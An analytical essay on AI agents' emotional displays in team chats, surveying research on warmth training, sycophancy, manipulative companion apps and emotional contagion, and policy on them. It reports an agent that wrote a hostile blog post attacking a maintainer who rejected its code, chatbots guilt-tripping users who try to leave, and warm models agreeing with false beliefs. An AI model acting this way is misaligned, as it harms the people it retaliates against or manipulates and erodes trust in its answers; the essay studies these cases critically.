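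The experiment could not have detected a change in tone as small as the one measured on Facebook. Oda and colleagues measured tone only for people who wrote at least 50 words both before and after the award, which left 50 to 68 people in each group. Reliably detecting a change that small (0.02 standard deviations) would take about 39,000 people per group.

Other users could see the award but not the message, so the experiment provides little evidence about displays in a shared channel. The researchers had considered adding public comments written by GPT-4, which would have been closer to such displays, but the comments were too generic and repetitive to pass as human. Like Facebook, they did not obtain informed consent, though their university's ethics board approved the experiment. They decided against collecting more data because the awards did not seem to benefit anybody.

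Oda and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of Reddit in which users imitated the sentiment and wording of bots' posts. Contagion would produce that pattern, but so would a person and a bot discussing the same bad news.

### How agents usually sound

Agents and people also differ in emotional tone when each group writes among itself. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang et al., 2026) compared Reddit with Moltbook, a similar site where agents post and people can only watch. The data cover about 148,000 agents during Moltbook's first month. A language model labelled the emotion in each text. The labels showed more joy and trust in the agents' writing, and more neutral content and much more anger in people's. Opening posts were hostile about equally often on the two sites, but people's comments were hostile far more often than agents'.

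The comparison is rough because a language model may judge other models' style differently from people's, and the two sites do not cover the same topics. More than half of Moltbook posts were commands for trading a digital token. Feng and colleagues cite research showing that people had started many of the site's best-known episodes, so some of the emotion may have come from the agents' owners. Still, the cheerful tone matches what Team Agent's users complained about.

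### An angry agent and a software project

In February 2026, an agent posting as MJ Rathbun sounded angry in a dispute with Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. The agent had submitted a change that made one operation about 36 percent faster. Mossdorf reported in *WTF* that Shambaugh closed the submission, citing the agent's own website and explaining that the task was for human contributors.

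The agent responded with a blog post about Shambaugh and linked to it in the project's discussion, adding, "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), describes the first as a "counterattack". It attributes the rejection to "ego and insecurity", accuses Shambaugh of hypocrisy for having merged a smaller speed-up of his own, and lists "Fight back" among the lessons learned.

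The agent's angry posts did not get its code accepted. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that the project had reserved the task for beginners to practice on, and that the maintainers later decided the improvement was too fragile to be worth making. The posts had more success with outsiders. Shambaugh, who calls the agent's post "emotionally compelling", estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full discussion.

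The person under attack made that estimate informally, from comments he happened to see. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports it as a quarter of the people who commented on the controversy, which is a stronger claim. The pattern he describes also has an obvious explanation that does not involve emotion. Readers of the agent's blog saw only one side of the argument, which included a specific charge of unfairness backed by numbers. A calm post making the same charge might have persuaded as many people. It might also have attracted far fewer readers, and nobody can tell from this one case.

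Some commentators doubted that the agent had acted alone. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said at the time that there was no way to know, and Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* found much of the coverage too credulous. The agent's anonymous operator then came forward. According to The Decoder, he said that he had not started the post about Shambaugh or read it before publication, and that he guided the agent day to day with short messages such as "Respond how you want." Shambaugh believes him on this point, though the operator had reason to play down his part.

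The operator also published the agent's personality file, which contained instructions to have strong opinions, not to "stand down" and to push back against people who tried to intimidate it. These instructions may well have been enough to produce the tone of the posts. If so, Team Agent's emojis and the matplotlib agent's anger both came from much the same source, a short description of the character each was supposed to play. But the agent was also invited to revise the file, so the operator may not have written every line.

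The agent later published an apology, but its conduct did not improve, at least at first. Willison (2026), a programmer who followed the case on his blog, noted that it seemed to be "still running riot" across other projects and writing about them. The operator said his contribution was to tell the agent to "act more professional", and he left it running for six days after the post about Shambaugh.

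404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes a second agent, Tom, that complained in a more wounded tone. Tom blogged about its ban, protesting that editors had interrogated it about whether it was "real enough" to have chosen its own topics. The posts clearly display distress, but they are not evidence that such displays change how editors treat agents or one another.

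Friendly messages can also annoy their recipients. Willison recalls that in December 2025 agents from AI Village, a public project in which several agents work together, sent prominent open-source developers unsolicited "acts of kindness". He calls the messages spam and a waste of the developers' time, though he considers them much less serious than the attack on Shambaugh.

In the comments under Shambaugh's article, an agent's expression of sympathy for him led two readers to argue with each other. The agent, which called itself Ember, left a long comment supporting Shambaugh and said that one detail of his story "will stay with me". One reader replied that nobody was reading this "AI generated slop". Another said this was false, since he had just read it and thought it was worth reading.

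## Tests of warm agents and of agents exposed to emotional messages

Team Agent's users could not easily tell whether its friendly manner also changed the content of its answers. To find out, researchers have to compare a warm version of a model with an otherwise identical one.

### Training a model to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, made this comparison with five models from 2024, ranging from a small version of Meta's Llama to OpenAI's GPT-4o. They took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style, with more empathy, informal language and validation, while keeping the facts and meaning unchanged. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies.

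The original and warm models answered questions about general knowledge, medicine, popular misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The original models gave wrong answers 4 to 35 percent of the time, depending on the test. The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the largest average increase on any of the four tests was 8.6 points. In a summary under the same title, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of asking whether coughing prevents heart attacks. Most models call the idea a hoax, while a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

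Personal remarks in the question could widen the gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but it shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. When the user stated a false belief, such as a guess that the capital of France is London, the gap was 11 points. It was 12.1 points when the message contained both a false belief and an emotion, so emotion seems to have added little once the user had stated a wrong answer.

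Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models wrote shorter replies, but adjusting for length reduced the gap only to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's knowledge score dropped, so a company that relied on such tests could have missed the problem. In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. Instructing a model to be warm, as Team Agent's developers did, had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be warm.

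### Whether warmth is to blame

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training conversations themselves caused much of the damage. They rebuilt the training set with more conversations (15,870) and trained three small models on either the original replies or warm rewrites. On the tests of general knowledge, medicine and misconceptions, the published scores imply an average fall of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones.

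This is a serious challenge, but it is hard to reconcile with the steady performance of the cold models. Differences between the experiments may explain the conflict. The cold training used larger models, which may withstand retraining better, and its replies had been rewritten by GPT-4o. The original replies probably came from older versions of ChatGPT, so newer models trained on them may have learned some of the older versions' mistakes.

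A second experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth itself does some harm. They trained the models on 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests. In one version of the examples, every answer was warm. In the other, the tone matched the subject, with direct answers in mathematics, firm ones to mistaken opinions and warm ones to people seeking emotional support. Training on uniformly warm answers lowered scores on a test of honesty under pressure by 9 to 23 points. Training on matched tones lowered them by 6 and 8 points in two models and raised them by 20 in the third. The test has only 125 questions, so the individual figures are imprecise, but uniform warmth did worse in every model.

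Their test of sycophancy could hardly have detected any harm from warmth, because even before training the three models resisted agreeing with the user in only 4 to 6 percent of cases. It is reasonable to think that retraining on unsuitable text damages small models and that warmth does further damage when the correct answer would disappoint the user.

Findings also differ on whether training models to be warmer weakens their safeguards. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, but Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training made models more likely to produce harmful output.

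Neither Ibrahim's team nor Shi's retrained the strongest models of 2026, so their results do not establish whether warmth training would do the same harm to those models. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more sycophantic when researchers steered it towards "loving" or "happy", which suggests that the problem did not end with the models of 2024.

People may also check a warm agent's answers less carefully. In *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI*, Brun, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 friends and relatives to seek help with an invented computer problem from a chatbot built on GPT-3.5. One version responded to the user's emotions, while the other addressed only the problem. People trusted the emotional version more (4.1 versus 3.1 out of 5), although it did not solve more problems. This was a small pilot for a university course, so the size of the difference is uncertain.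 If the pattern holds, a warm manner that makes an agent's answers less reliable would also make a team less inclined to check them.

### Companion apps that object to a goodbye

Some commercial chatbots use emotional displays to keep people talking. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, recorded how six popular companion apps responded when a user tried to leave. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the chatbot before the researchers' software sent a goodbye. The researchers ran 200 of these conversations for each app and classified the replies to the goodbye.

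| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and about a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the chatbot. The abstract describes 1,200 "real farewells" and reports a manipulation rate of 37 percent. The apps' replies were real, but the users were simulated. The 37 percent also excludes Flourish, a wellness app, and the rate across all six apps was 31 percent. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, so some of the neediness may have come from how those characters were written rather than from a company's plan to keep users online.

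De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect of such replies by having 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Further messages per person | Further time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| A plea not to leave, because Jessie needs the person | 0.93 | 42 |
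| Surprise that the person is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| A description of grabbing the person's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| A wish to say one more thing first | 3.60 | 98 |

The published claim that manipulation increased engagement by up to 14 times is roughly correct for the number of messages. The largest increase in engagement time was about sixfold.

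The most effective reply, which was also the least emotional, hinted at something unsaid, and people asked what it was. The needy plea kept them only 26 seconds longer than a polite goodbye did. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had written back after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, even after the chatbot had pretended to grab them. People's ratings of their own feelings suggested that they continued out of curiosity and anger, not guilt or enjoyment. Guilt might matter more to someone who has used a companion chatbot for months.

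Needy replies could also lose the company users. When another 1,137 people imagined receiving one of these replies, the plea raised their intention to stop using the app from 46 to 70 on a 100-point scale. That intention was only 43 for the reply expressing a wish to say one more thing, so a company concerned only about annoying its customers would have little reason to remove that reply.

All of these conversations involved only one person and one chatbot. If an agent in a team chat begged Ines not to log off, Marek and Joy would see it too. They might feel sorry for the agent or ask somebody to switch it off.

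### Distress and the advice a model gives

Emotional messages can also change what an agent does. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in August in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement*, using six commercial models, all newer than those in the warmth experiment. A simulated user was set on one of three rash decisions: leaving a job to write full-time with 500 followers and an income of about $75 a month, borrowing money for a three-month-old online shop, or emigrating without a job or visa arranged.

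People who express strong emotions also tend to write more, so the researchers presented the same facts in three ways. The user gave them in a single message, spread them over several unemotional messages, or spread them over the same number of messages with added expressions of burnout, loneliness and desperation. Another model scored how strongly each response endorsed the plan, from 0 to 100. The average score was 12.2 for the single message, 18.6 for the longer unemotional conversation and 31.5 for the distressed one.

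| Model | Endorsement without emotion | Endorsement with distress |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 |

Distress raised endorsement in five of the six models. Claude Opus 4.8 showed no significant change, and Shin and colleagues report that it responded to signs of vulnerability with more caution. The effect is therefore avoidable, but paying for a company's best model does not guarantee this, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the largest increase.

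The experiment is less conclusive about length. Spreading the facts over several messages raised endorsement by 6.4 points, half as much as adding distress did. That increase was not statistically significant (*p* = .083), but length may still have an effect.

The scores also combine the advice with its tone. Supportive tone was one of eight equally weighted items, so moving it from the lowest rating to the highest would add 12.5 points, almost as much as the average effect of distress. Encouragement and praise were separate items. A model that gave the same warnings more kindly would therefore be scored as endorsing the plan more. Burnout is also a fair reason to consider leaving a job, so the distressed user had given the model some relevant new information. A second scoring model produced a similar effect, and two human coders ranked a sample of responses in roughly the same order. These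 checks make a biased scorer unlikely, but they do not show whether the model gave worse advice or was only kinder.

Emotional wording does not always make a model more agreeable. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 test questions, the small models they tested usually became somewhat more honest. But Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning questions fell from 43 to 29 percent, and the model sometimes directed the user to crisis support instead of answering. An agent that made such a referral in a team chat would embarrass someone who had only complained about a bad day before asking a question.

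### Agents that read distressing text

Distressing text can influence a model even when the text is unrelated to the task. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025) found that GPT-4 reported more anxiety after reading traumatic stories. Mindfulness exercises lowered the reported anxiety, though not to its starting level. Tests of models' behavior are more informative than these self-reports.

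Shopping agents chose less healthy groceries after reading traumatic stories. But in a gambling task, inducing emotions did not significantly change agents' choices on average, although anger could make them less sensitive to penalties. *Deal Me Maybe* (2026) assigned emotions to a buyer agent and a seller agent through their instructions, and found a trade-off between reaching a deal and bargaining power.

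### Alarm spreading among agents

When several agents share a space, each agent's display becomes part of the others' input. In *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) simulated crowds in which a language model controlled each member's mood. About every three seconds, the model received a written description of an agent's neighbours, including their faces, gestures and voices. It returned two numbers, one for how pleasant the agent's mood should be and one for how agitated, and the agent's mood moved halfway towards those values. In the simulation, "panic" means a pair of numbers representing an unpleasant, agitated mood.

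In one scenario, 26 agents stood in a long lane, and four at one end were panicking. When the agents ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, alarm spread along the lane at about a metre a second. Of the agents within 12 metres of the source, 97 percent panicked at some point, compared with 15 percent of those farthest away. When the agents could not perceive one another's expressions, the share of mood readings in the panic range fell from 60 to 9 percent.

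The result depended heavily on the model. With GPT-4o-mini, alarm did not spread to any other agent in 20 runs. The four agents that were supposed to start the panic showed signs of alarm only 3 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent with Gemini. The others therefore had almost nothing to react to, so the test does not show whether they would have become alarmed if a neighbour had been more expressive.

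Agents also panicked more when they were instructed to have more neurotic (anxiety-prone) personalities. In a building with an ambiguous alarm and no panicking agent, 30 percent of readings were in the panic range when the agents' average neuroticism was low, and 92 percent when it was high. Calm agents reduced panic only slightly. In a crowd of 24 with one panicking member, adding four calm agents lowered panic among the rest from 77 to 69 percent of readings.

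Some contagion was bound to occur, because Durupinar instructed the model to update each agent's mood based on what the agent perceived. How agents interpreted the displays is more informative. According to their logged reasoning, they took a fearful face as a sign of someone's private state, but took pointing or shielding as evidence of a threat. Gestures were also followed by panic more often than faces were. This resembles how people draw inferences from others' emotions. In a team chat, an agent's message that it has stopped a payment might alarm other agents more than a message that it is worried.

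Simulations like this are weak evidence of how people would react. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, used eight models to simulate chatroom conversations among two to eight agents. The agents' messages were more positive and more repetitive than those in human chats. A simulated team would probably be a poor substitute for Ines, Marek and Joy, although it could help predict how several agents in the same channel would affect one another.

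### One person's distress in a shared channel

None of these experiments tested several people taking advice from the same agent, so applying their results to a shared channel is an inference. Suppose Ines writes that she is exhausted and cannot face another week with the client, and an hour later Marek asks the agent whether the team should drop the client. If the agent has read the whole thread, Ines's distress may influence its answer to Marek, which Joy will also read.

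In the tests by Shin and colleagues, the distressed person was also the one asking for advice. The effect might not carry over to a colleague's question, particularly if the model keeps track of who is upset. Ibrahim and colleagues likewise tested users who were both sad and mistaken. In a team, Ines could be sad while Marek holds the false belief, and it is unknown whether a warm model would then be more likely to agree with Marek.

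If distress does carry over, sharing an agent makes its mistakes harder to notice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent endorses a bad plan 10 percent of the time, or 25 percent after reading a distressed message. If three colleagues ask separate agents and only one colleague is distressed, the chance that all three get bad advice is 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 400. In a shared channel, all three get the same answer, so the chance is one in four. The first figure is too low for real agents, because copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. But with separate agents, a colleague who received different advice would have a reason to object.

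A group also has an advantage over a lone user, because Marek may know that the client pays half the team's salaries and point this out. The agent's warmth could make that harder, because once the agent has publicly sympathised with Ines and supported dropping the client, Marek would have to contradict a distressed colleague as well as the agent.

Researchers could test the inference without recruiting a team by writing several versions of a conversation among three people, with the same facts in each. The person asking for advice would express distress in some versions, a colleague would in others, and nobody would in the rest. The researchers would need to score the agent's recommendation separately from its tone, so that they did not count a kinder refusal as agreement.

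## Whether agents should simulate emotion: arguments, rules and design choices

When an agent expresses sympathy for a worker in front of her colleagues, the whole group may conclude that it cares about her. If it doesn't, the display has misled them, even if the agent's advice is sound. Philosophers were raising this objection to robots long before language models were used in team chats.

### The deception argument

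In *The March of the Robot Dogs* (2002), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that elderly people benefit much from a robot pet only if they delude themselves about it, for instance by believing that it is pleased to see them. He thought this delusion was bad for them even if they enjoyed it, because people have a weak duty to see the world accurately. *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), which he wrote with Linda Sparrow, extended the argument to robots in aged care. They argued that a machine cannot meet people's social and emotional needs, and that it is disrespectful to give people one that only seems to.

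Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, spent years watching people use machines that simulate emotion. She describes an elderly woman, Miriam, who was sad after a break with her son and comforted Paro, a robot seal, as if it were sad too. Miriam seemed to feel better. Turkle objected that nothing in the seal had understood Miriam, and she insists that "simulated feeling is never feeling". She also worries that people who get used to undemanding company will expect less of one another.

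Applied to an agent's apology for a missed deadline, the argument has four steps:

1. The apology invites people to believe that the agent regrets the failure and will try to prevent another.
2. That belief is false.
3. The apology comforts people because they hold the belief.
4. It is wrong to comfort people by giving them a false belief they have not agreed to.

The belief in the first step has two parts, regret and commitment, and either can be true without the other. A program with no feelings can be committed in a practical sense if its developers built it to correct its reminders after each failure. Another program might promise to post less and change nothing. People plan their work around what they expect an agent to do, so a false belief about commitment usually harms them more than a false belief about regret. Commitment is also much easier to check than regret.

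Somebody must also be responsible for the deception. A language model may apologise because it learned to from human writing, without a designer deciding that it should. Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey argued in 2021 that robots can deceive people even if nobody intends it, and that the effects on those people matter more than the motives. That seems right for an office, where Joy would misjudge the reminders whether the apology came from a designer or the training data.

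### Replies, and how they fare in a group

Defenders of emotional displays point out that people in service roles also show emotions they do not feel. Passengers know that smiling is part of a flight attendant's job, so few of them feel deceived. Turkle could answer that the attendant is still a person who would care if a passenger collapsed, whereas a program shows kindness without any such concern. The comparison also depends on a convention that everybody knows, and teams have no settled convention about agents. One of Team Agent's users took its social manner as a sign that it understood the team, while others saw its praise as sycophancy.

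Another reply is that people may know the display is empty and not mind, just as adults read novels and talk to their cars without being wronged. This is a strong answer to the fourth step when one informed person interacts with one agent, although a display can still affect people who know it is automatic.

The argument that people consent to an agent's simulated warmth is much weaker in a group, because one member cannot consent for another. If nine people in ten regard the warmth as a harmless convention and teams form at random, the chance that everyone in a team of three sees it that way is 0.9³, or 73 percent. In a team of ten, it is 35 percent. Colleagues influence one another, so their opinions would cluster more than this calculation assumes, but in a large channel somebody will almost certainly take the display at face value.

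A display may also harm someone other than the person who accepts it. Ines can enjoy the agent's praise even though she knows it is automatic, while Marek, who knows this too, can still resent that the only public thanks went to the colleague who was late. His complaint is about fairness, which the deception argument doesn't address.

The philosopher John Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), distinguishes a robot that appears to have a capacity it lacks from one that hides a capacity it has. He doubts that the first is deception if the robot behaves consistently, and considers the second the more serious betrayal. On this view, an agent's sympathy for Ines matters less than what the agent does with her reply. If she confides in it privately and it later draws on this in the team channel, its warmth has helped to hide its ability to do so. According to Qadri and colleagues, Team Agent's developers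 guarded against this by keeping private conversations out of the information the agent could use in group spaces. Some users then found the agent less useful, because they wanted it to act discreetly on what they had told it.

A third reply challenges the second step, since an emotional display can truthfully report the state of a task. "I'm worried about these figures" may mean that two sources disagree and the agent could not reconcile them. If the agent writes this only when there is such a problem, Joy learns about a real problem from it. Ines may still read it as a sign that the agent cares about the team. The agent can avoid this misreading by naming the two sources instead of expressing worry, but then it loses the emotional word that gets busy people's attention.

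Functional emotions complicate this reply. If a pattern in a model represents desperation and makes cheating more likely, words of desperation could be an accurate warning even if the model feels nothing. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that such mechanisms may help guide what the assistant does, as emotions do in people. But a model's wording does not reliably reveal these patterns, so a team cannot assume that an expression of worry reflects one.

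The deception argument is strong against displays that imply a commitment the agent will not keep, and against sympathy that invites people to confide in the agent under a false impression, but it is weak against a routine "thanks".

### A dispute about training models to show feelings

Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI division, argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AI systems have no feelings and that "we must not train them to act as though they do". His main concern is control. He expects a system that has learned it may be conscious to act as if it were entitled to freedoms and protections, which would make it harder to contain. He criticises Anthropic for telling Claude, in the constitution it uses in training, that questions about its moral status and consciousness remain "deeply uncertain".

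Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, takes nearly the opposite view of emotional expression. To the extent that Claude has something like emotions, Anthropic wants Claude to be able to express them in appropriate contexts. It especially wants to avoid Claude systematically masking its internal states, including negative ones. The constitution adds that a good professional adjusts emotional expression to the setting, and that Claude should often do the same.

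Each policy goes wrong if its assumption about models is wrong. If Suleyman is right that models are "internally hollow", an agent that tells a team it is anxious describes itself falsely. If models do have states that affect their conduct, training them never to show those states could teach them to conceal. Suleyman states his premise as fact, although existing experiments cannot establish whether a model feels anything. His concern about control does not depend entirely on that premise, because a system might demand rights without having feelings. But he is describing a risk, and the excerpts he quotes from the constitution are not evidence that Claude behaves this way.

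An agent in an office can avoid much of this dispute by reporting facts about its work. For example, "I have failed this test four times and have no honest fix" is useful to the team and true whichever view is correct.

### Laws in force

By December 2026, the European Union, China and California all had rules affecting emotional displays by AI, but none of these rules bans an agent from apologising, joking or posting a heart.

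| Rule | What it covers | Whether it reaches an agent in a team chat |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, disclosure | AI systems that interact directly with people | Yes, unless it is obvious that the agent is AI |
| EU AI Act, manipulation | Manipulative or deceptive techniques likely to cause significant harm | Yes, but ordinary warmth would rarely qualify |
| EU AI Act, emotion recognition at work | Inferring workers' emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices | Only if the agent reads such data |
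| China's measures on human-like interactive services | Services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public | Probably not, unless emotional interaction is part of the service |
| California's companion chatbot law | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Usually not, because it exempts business tools |

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI by the time they first interact with it. A clear label beside the agent's name would normally be enough, and would also inform people who join the channel later. The duty concerns the agent's identity, so a labelled agent can say it is heartbroken without breaching it.

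Article 5 prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. It is unusually well suited to a shared channel because it covers distortion of a group's behaviour as well as an individual's, and harm to somebody other than the person influenced. But the threshold is high. The agent's praise annoyed Marek without seriously harming him. An agent that feigned distress to push a team into a ruinous contract would be much more likely to violate the article. Fines for prohibited practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

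The same article bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not restrict agents from showing emotion. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data but not from written text. An agent could therefore infer from Marek's typed words that he is angry, but it would fall under the ban if it joined a meeting and inferred this from his voice. The distinction matters because Team Agent could already join meetings, and other workplace agents are gaining voices.

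In December 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration published draft measures covering services that simulate human personality, thinking and communication style while interacting emotionally with users. The draft prohibited "emotional traps" that lead people into unreasonable decisions, and barred providers from making dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave an emotional companion. These provisions apply much more directly to companion apps that pressure users to stay when they say goodbye than to an agent that says thank you in a team chat. A friendly deadline tracker would be a marginal case at most, and an agent that a company built for its own staff would probably fall outside the draft, which covered services offered to the public.

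California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires a clear notice if a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human. It also adds protections for minors and people at risk of suicide. The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service, business operations and productivity. An employer that offered its agent to lonely remote staff as a friend could therefore find it harder to rely on the exemption than one that used the same software only to track deadlines.

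These laws mostly deal with one user at a time. They would apply to an agent that posed as a person, and perhaps to one that exploited somebody's loneliness. They barely address public praise that divides colleagues or an emoji that makes a team think someone is helping.

### Developers' policies and a voluntary standard

Developers' own documents give more guidance on tone than the laws do. Besides its passage on emotional expression, Anthropic's constitution says Claude should not tell even white lies and should appeal to people's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. By that standard, an agent built on Claude should not call Ines's late work amazing unless it has some basis for thinking so. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants and is not evidence of how an agent will behave. Sofroniew and colleagues studied emotion concepts in a model released before this version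 of the constitution, so their results cannot show whether the policy works.

OpenAI has moved away from prescribing a tone. An earlier version of its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, set a default style that OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* summarised as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Joanne Jang, who then led model behaviour work at OpenAI, explained in 2025 that ChatGPT might answer "I'm doing well" to a polite question because reminding people that it has no feelings becomes tiresome. The aim was for ChatGPT to be warm without suggesting that it has an inner life. That distinction is sensible, but "I'm doing well" doesn't express it, so users have to make it themselves.

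OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains one of them, care, as attending to affected people's circumstances, following social and professional norms, and doing reliable work. OpenAI removed most of the detailed rules on style, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that style should now depend more on users' preferences. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should still not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the document.

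In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected that OpenAI had removed passages on kindness and loving humanity as if they were matters of style. He has a point, because someone can care about a colleague's interests and still speak in a very dry tone. However, a model may treat people just as well under the new heading of care, and we cannot tell from the change in wording alone.

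Relying on users' preferences works better with one user than with several. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked developers' instructions above users' and had a later instruction replace an earlier one of the same rank (OpenAI, 2025). Mowshowitz found the hierarchy essentially unchanged in the 2026 update. Suppose a company's software passes everyone's messages to the model as coming from users of equal rank. Marek asks the agent to stop praising people, and an hour later Ines asks it to be more encouraging. Read literally, the rule requires the agent to follow Ines's request because it came later. A developer can prevent this by fixing the tone or specifying who may change it, since the developer's instruction would outrank both users' requests.

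The October 2025 version also let context override weaker defaults, even when no one had explicitly asked for the change. If a channel is full of jokes, a model might reasonably take that as permission to joke, even though the quieter members haven't agreed to it.

In 2024, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 7014, a voluntary standard on "emulated empathy". It sets out ethical considerations and practices for designing and using systems that identify, respond to or simulate emotional states. A team could use it to find out who might be affected by an agent's displays before introducing the agent, but the team would still have to decide for itself whether the agent should send hearts.

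### A neutral tone

The simplest design is an agent that does not simulate emotion. At five past twelve, it would have written that the report was due at noon and the tables were missing. That message makes no claim about the agent's feelings and does not rank Ines above Marek. The design also avoids the loss of accuracy that can result from training a model to be warm.

Neutrality has drawbacks too. In the railway game, groups talked less with the neutral robot than with the vulnerable one. Some of Team Agent's users valued its sociability, and an anxious reader may find a bare statement cold. Removing every emotional word can also remove useful emphasis, for example on a missed deadline that matters far more than the others.

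There is little evidence for using a neutral agent in a real team. The experiments with robots lasted one session, and the long study of classroom teams changed what the agent contributed as well as its tone. Nobody has given comparable office teams friendly and neutral versions of the same agent for several months. How developers make an agent neutral could also matter. Instructing it to leave out exclamation marks is a smaller change than training it never to express distress, which might teach it to hide problems.

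### Displays tied to the state of the work

Developers could instead let an agent show emotion only when a checkable fact supports the display. The agent would apologise only after software had recorded its error and a correction, and the apology would name both. It would put the eyes emoji on a request only after accepting it. These rules would address empty apologies and false signs that somebody is helping, while leaving the agent some ways to get attention.

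A team could check whether an agent's emotional displays are informative. Suppose an agent expresses doubt about 50 answers, of which 20 are wrong, and shows no doubt about another 200, of which 10 are wrong. The error rates are 40 and 5 percent, so its doubt is worth heeding. If both rates were 12 percent, its doubt would not help the team identify wrong answers. The comparison takes some effort because people have to check the confident answers as well as the doubtful ones.

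Experiments with games support the principle, since people used a partner's regret or joy to predict its next move. The experiments do not show that the design works in an office, where one colleague may read a message as information about the task and another may read it as a sign of friendship. Emotional displays should also be tied to records outside the model, such as failed tests, because a model can write calmly while it cheats.

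This design also gives the agent little way to express sympathy. If a colleague's father has died, the agent has no task state to report. It could offer to move that person's deadlines and leave the condolences to people.

### Settings chosen by the team

Because people disagree about friendliness in agents, one default manner won't suit every team. Qadri and colleagues therefore recommend letting each team define its agent's persona and limits. One interviewee proposed a code of conduct for agents, with rules for the whole organisation and adjustments for each team.

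Team Agent already had some of this flexibility. Each team had its own copy, with separate memory and optional instructions. People could add the tag "#NoAgent" to a message or document to stop the agent from reading it, and every member signed a consent agreement before the agent joined. One interviewee still felt the agent had been forced on the team. Signing an agreement at the start is evidently not enough to make people feel they chose an agent, particularly if they did not know how it would behave.

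A team-wide setting also imposes the majority's choice on the minority. If three of five colleagues vote for a cheerful agent, the other two receive its cheerful messages as well. Software could rewrite each message to suit its reader, but then colleagues would see different words, and one could not tell whether another was reacting to praise that only the other had seen. A better compromise might be for the agent to post in the shared channel in the most restrained tone that any member requests, and to be warmer in private conversations with those who want it. This gives each member a veto over warmth in the channel, but such a veto is easier to accept than most.

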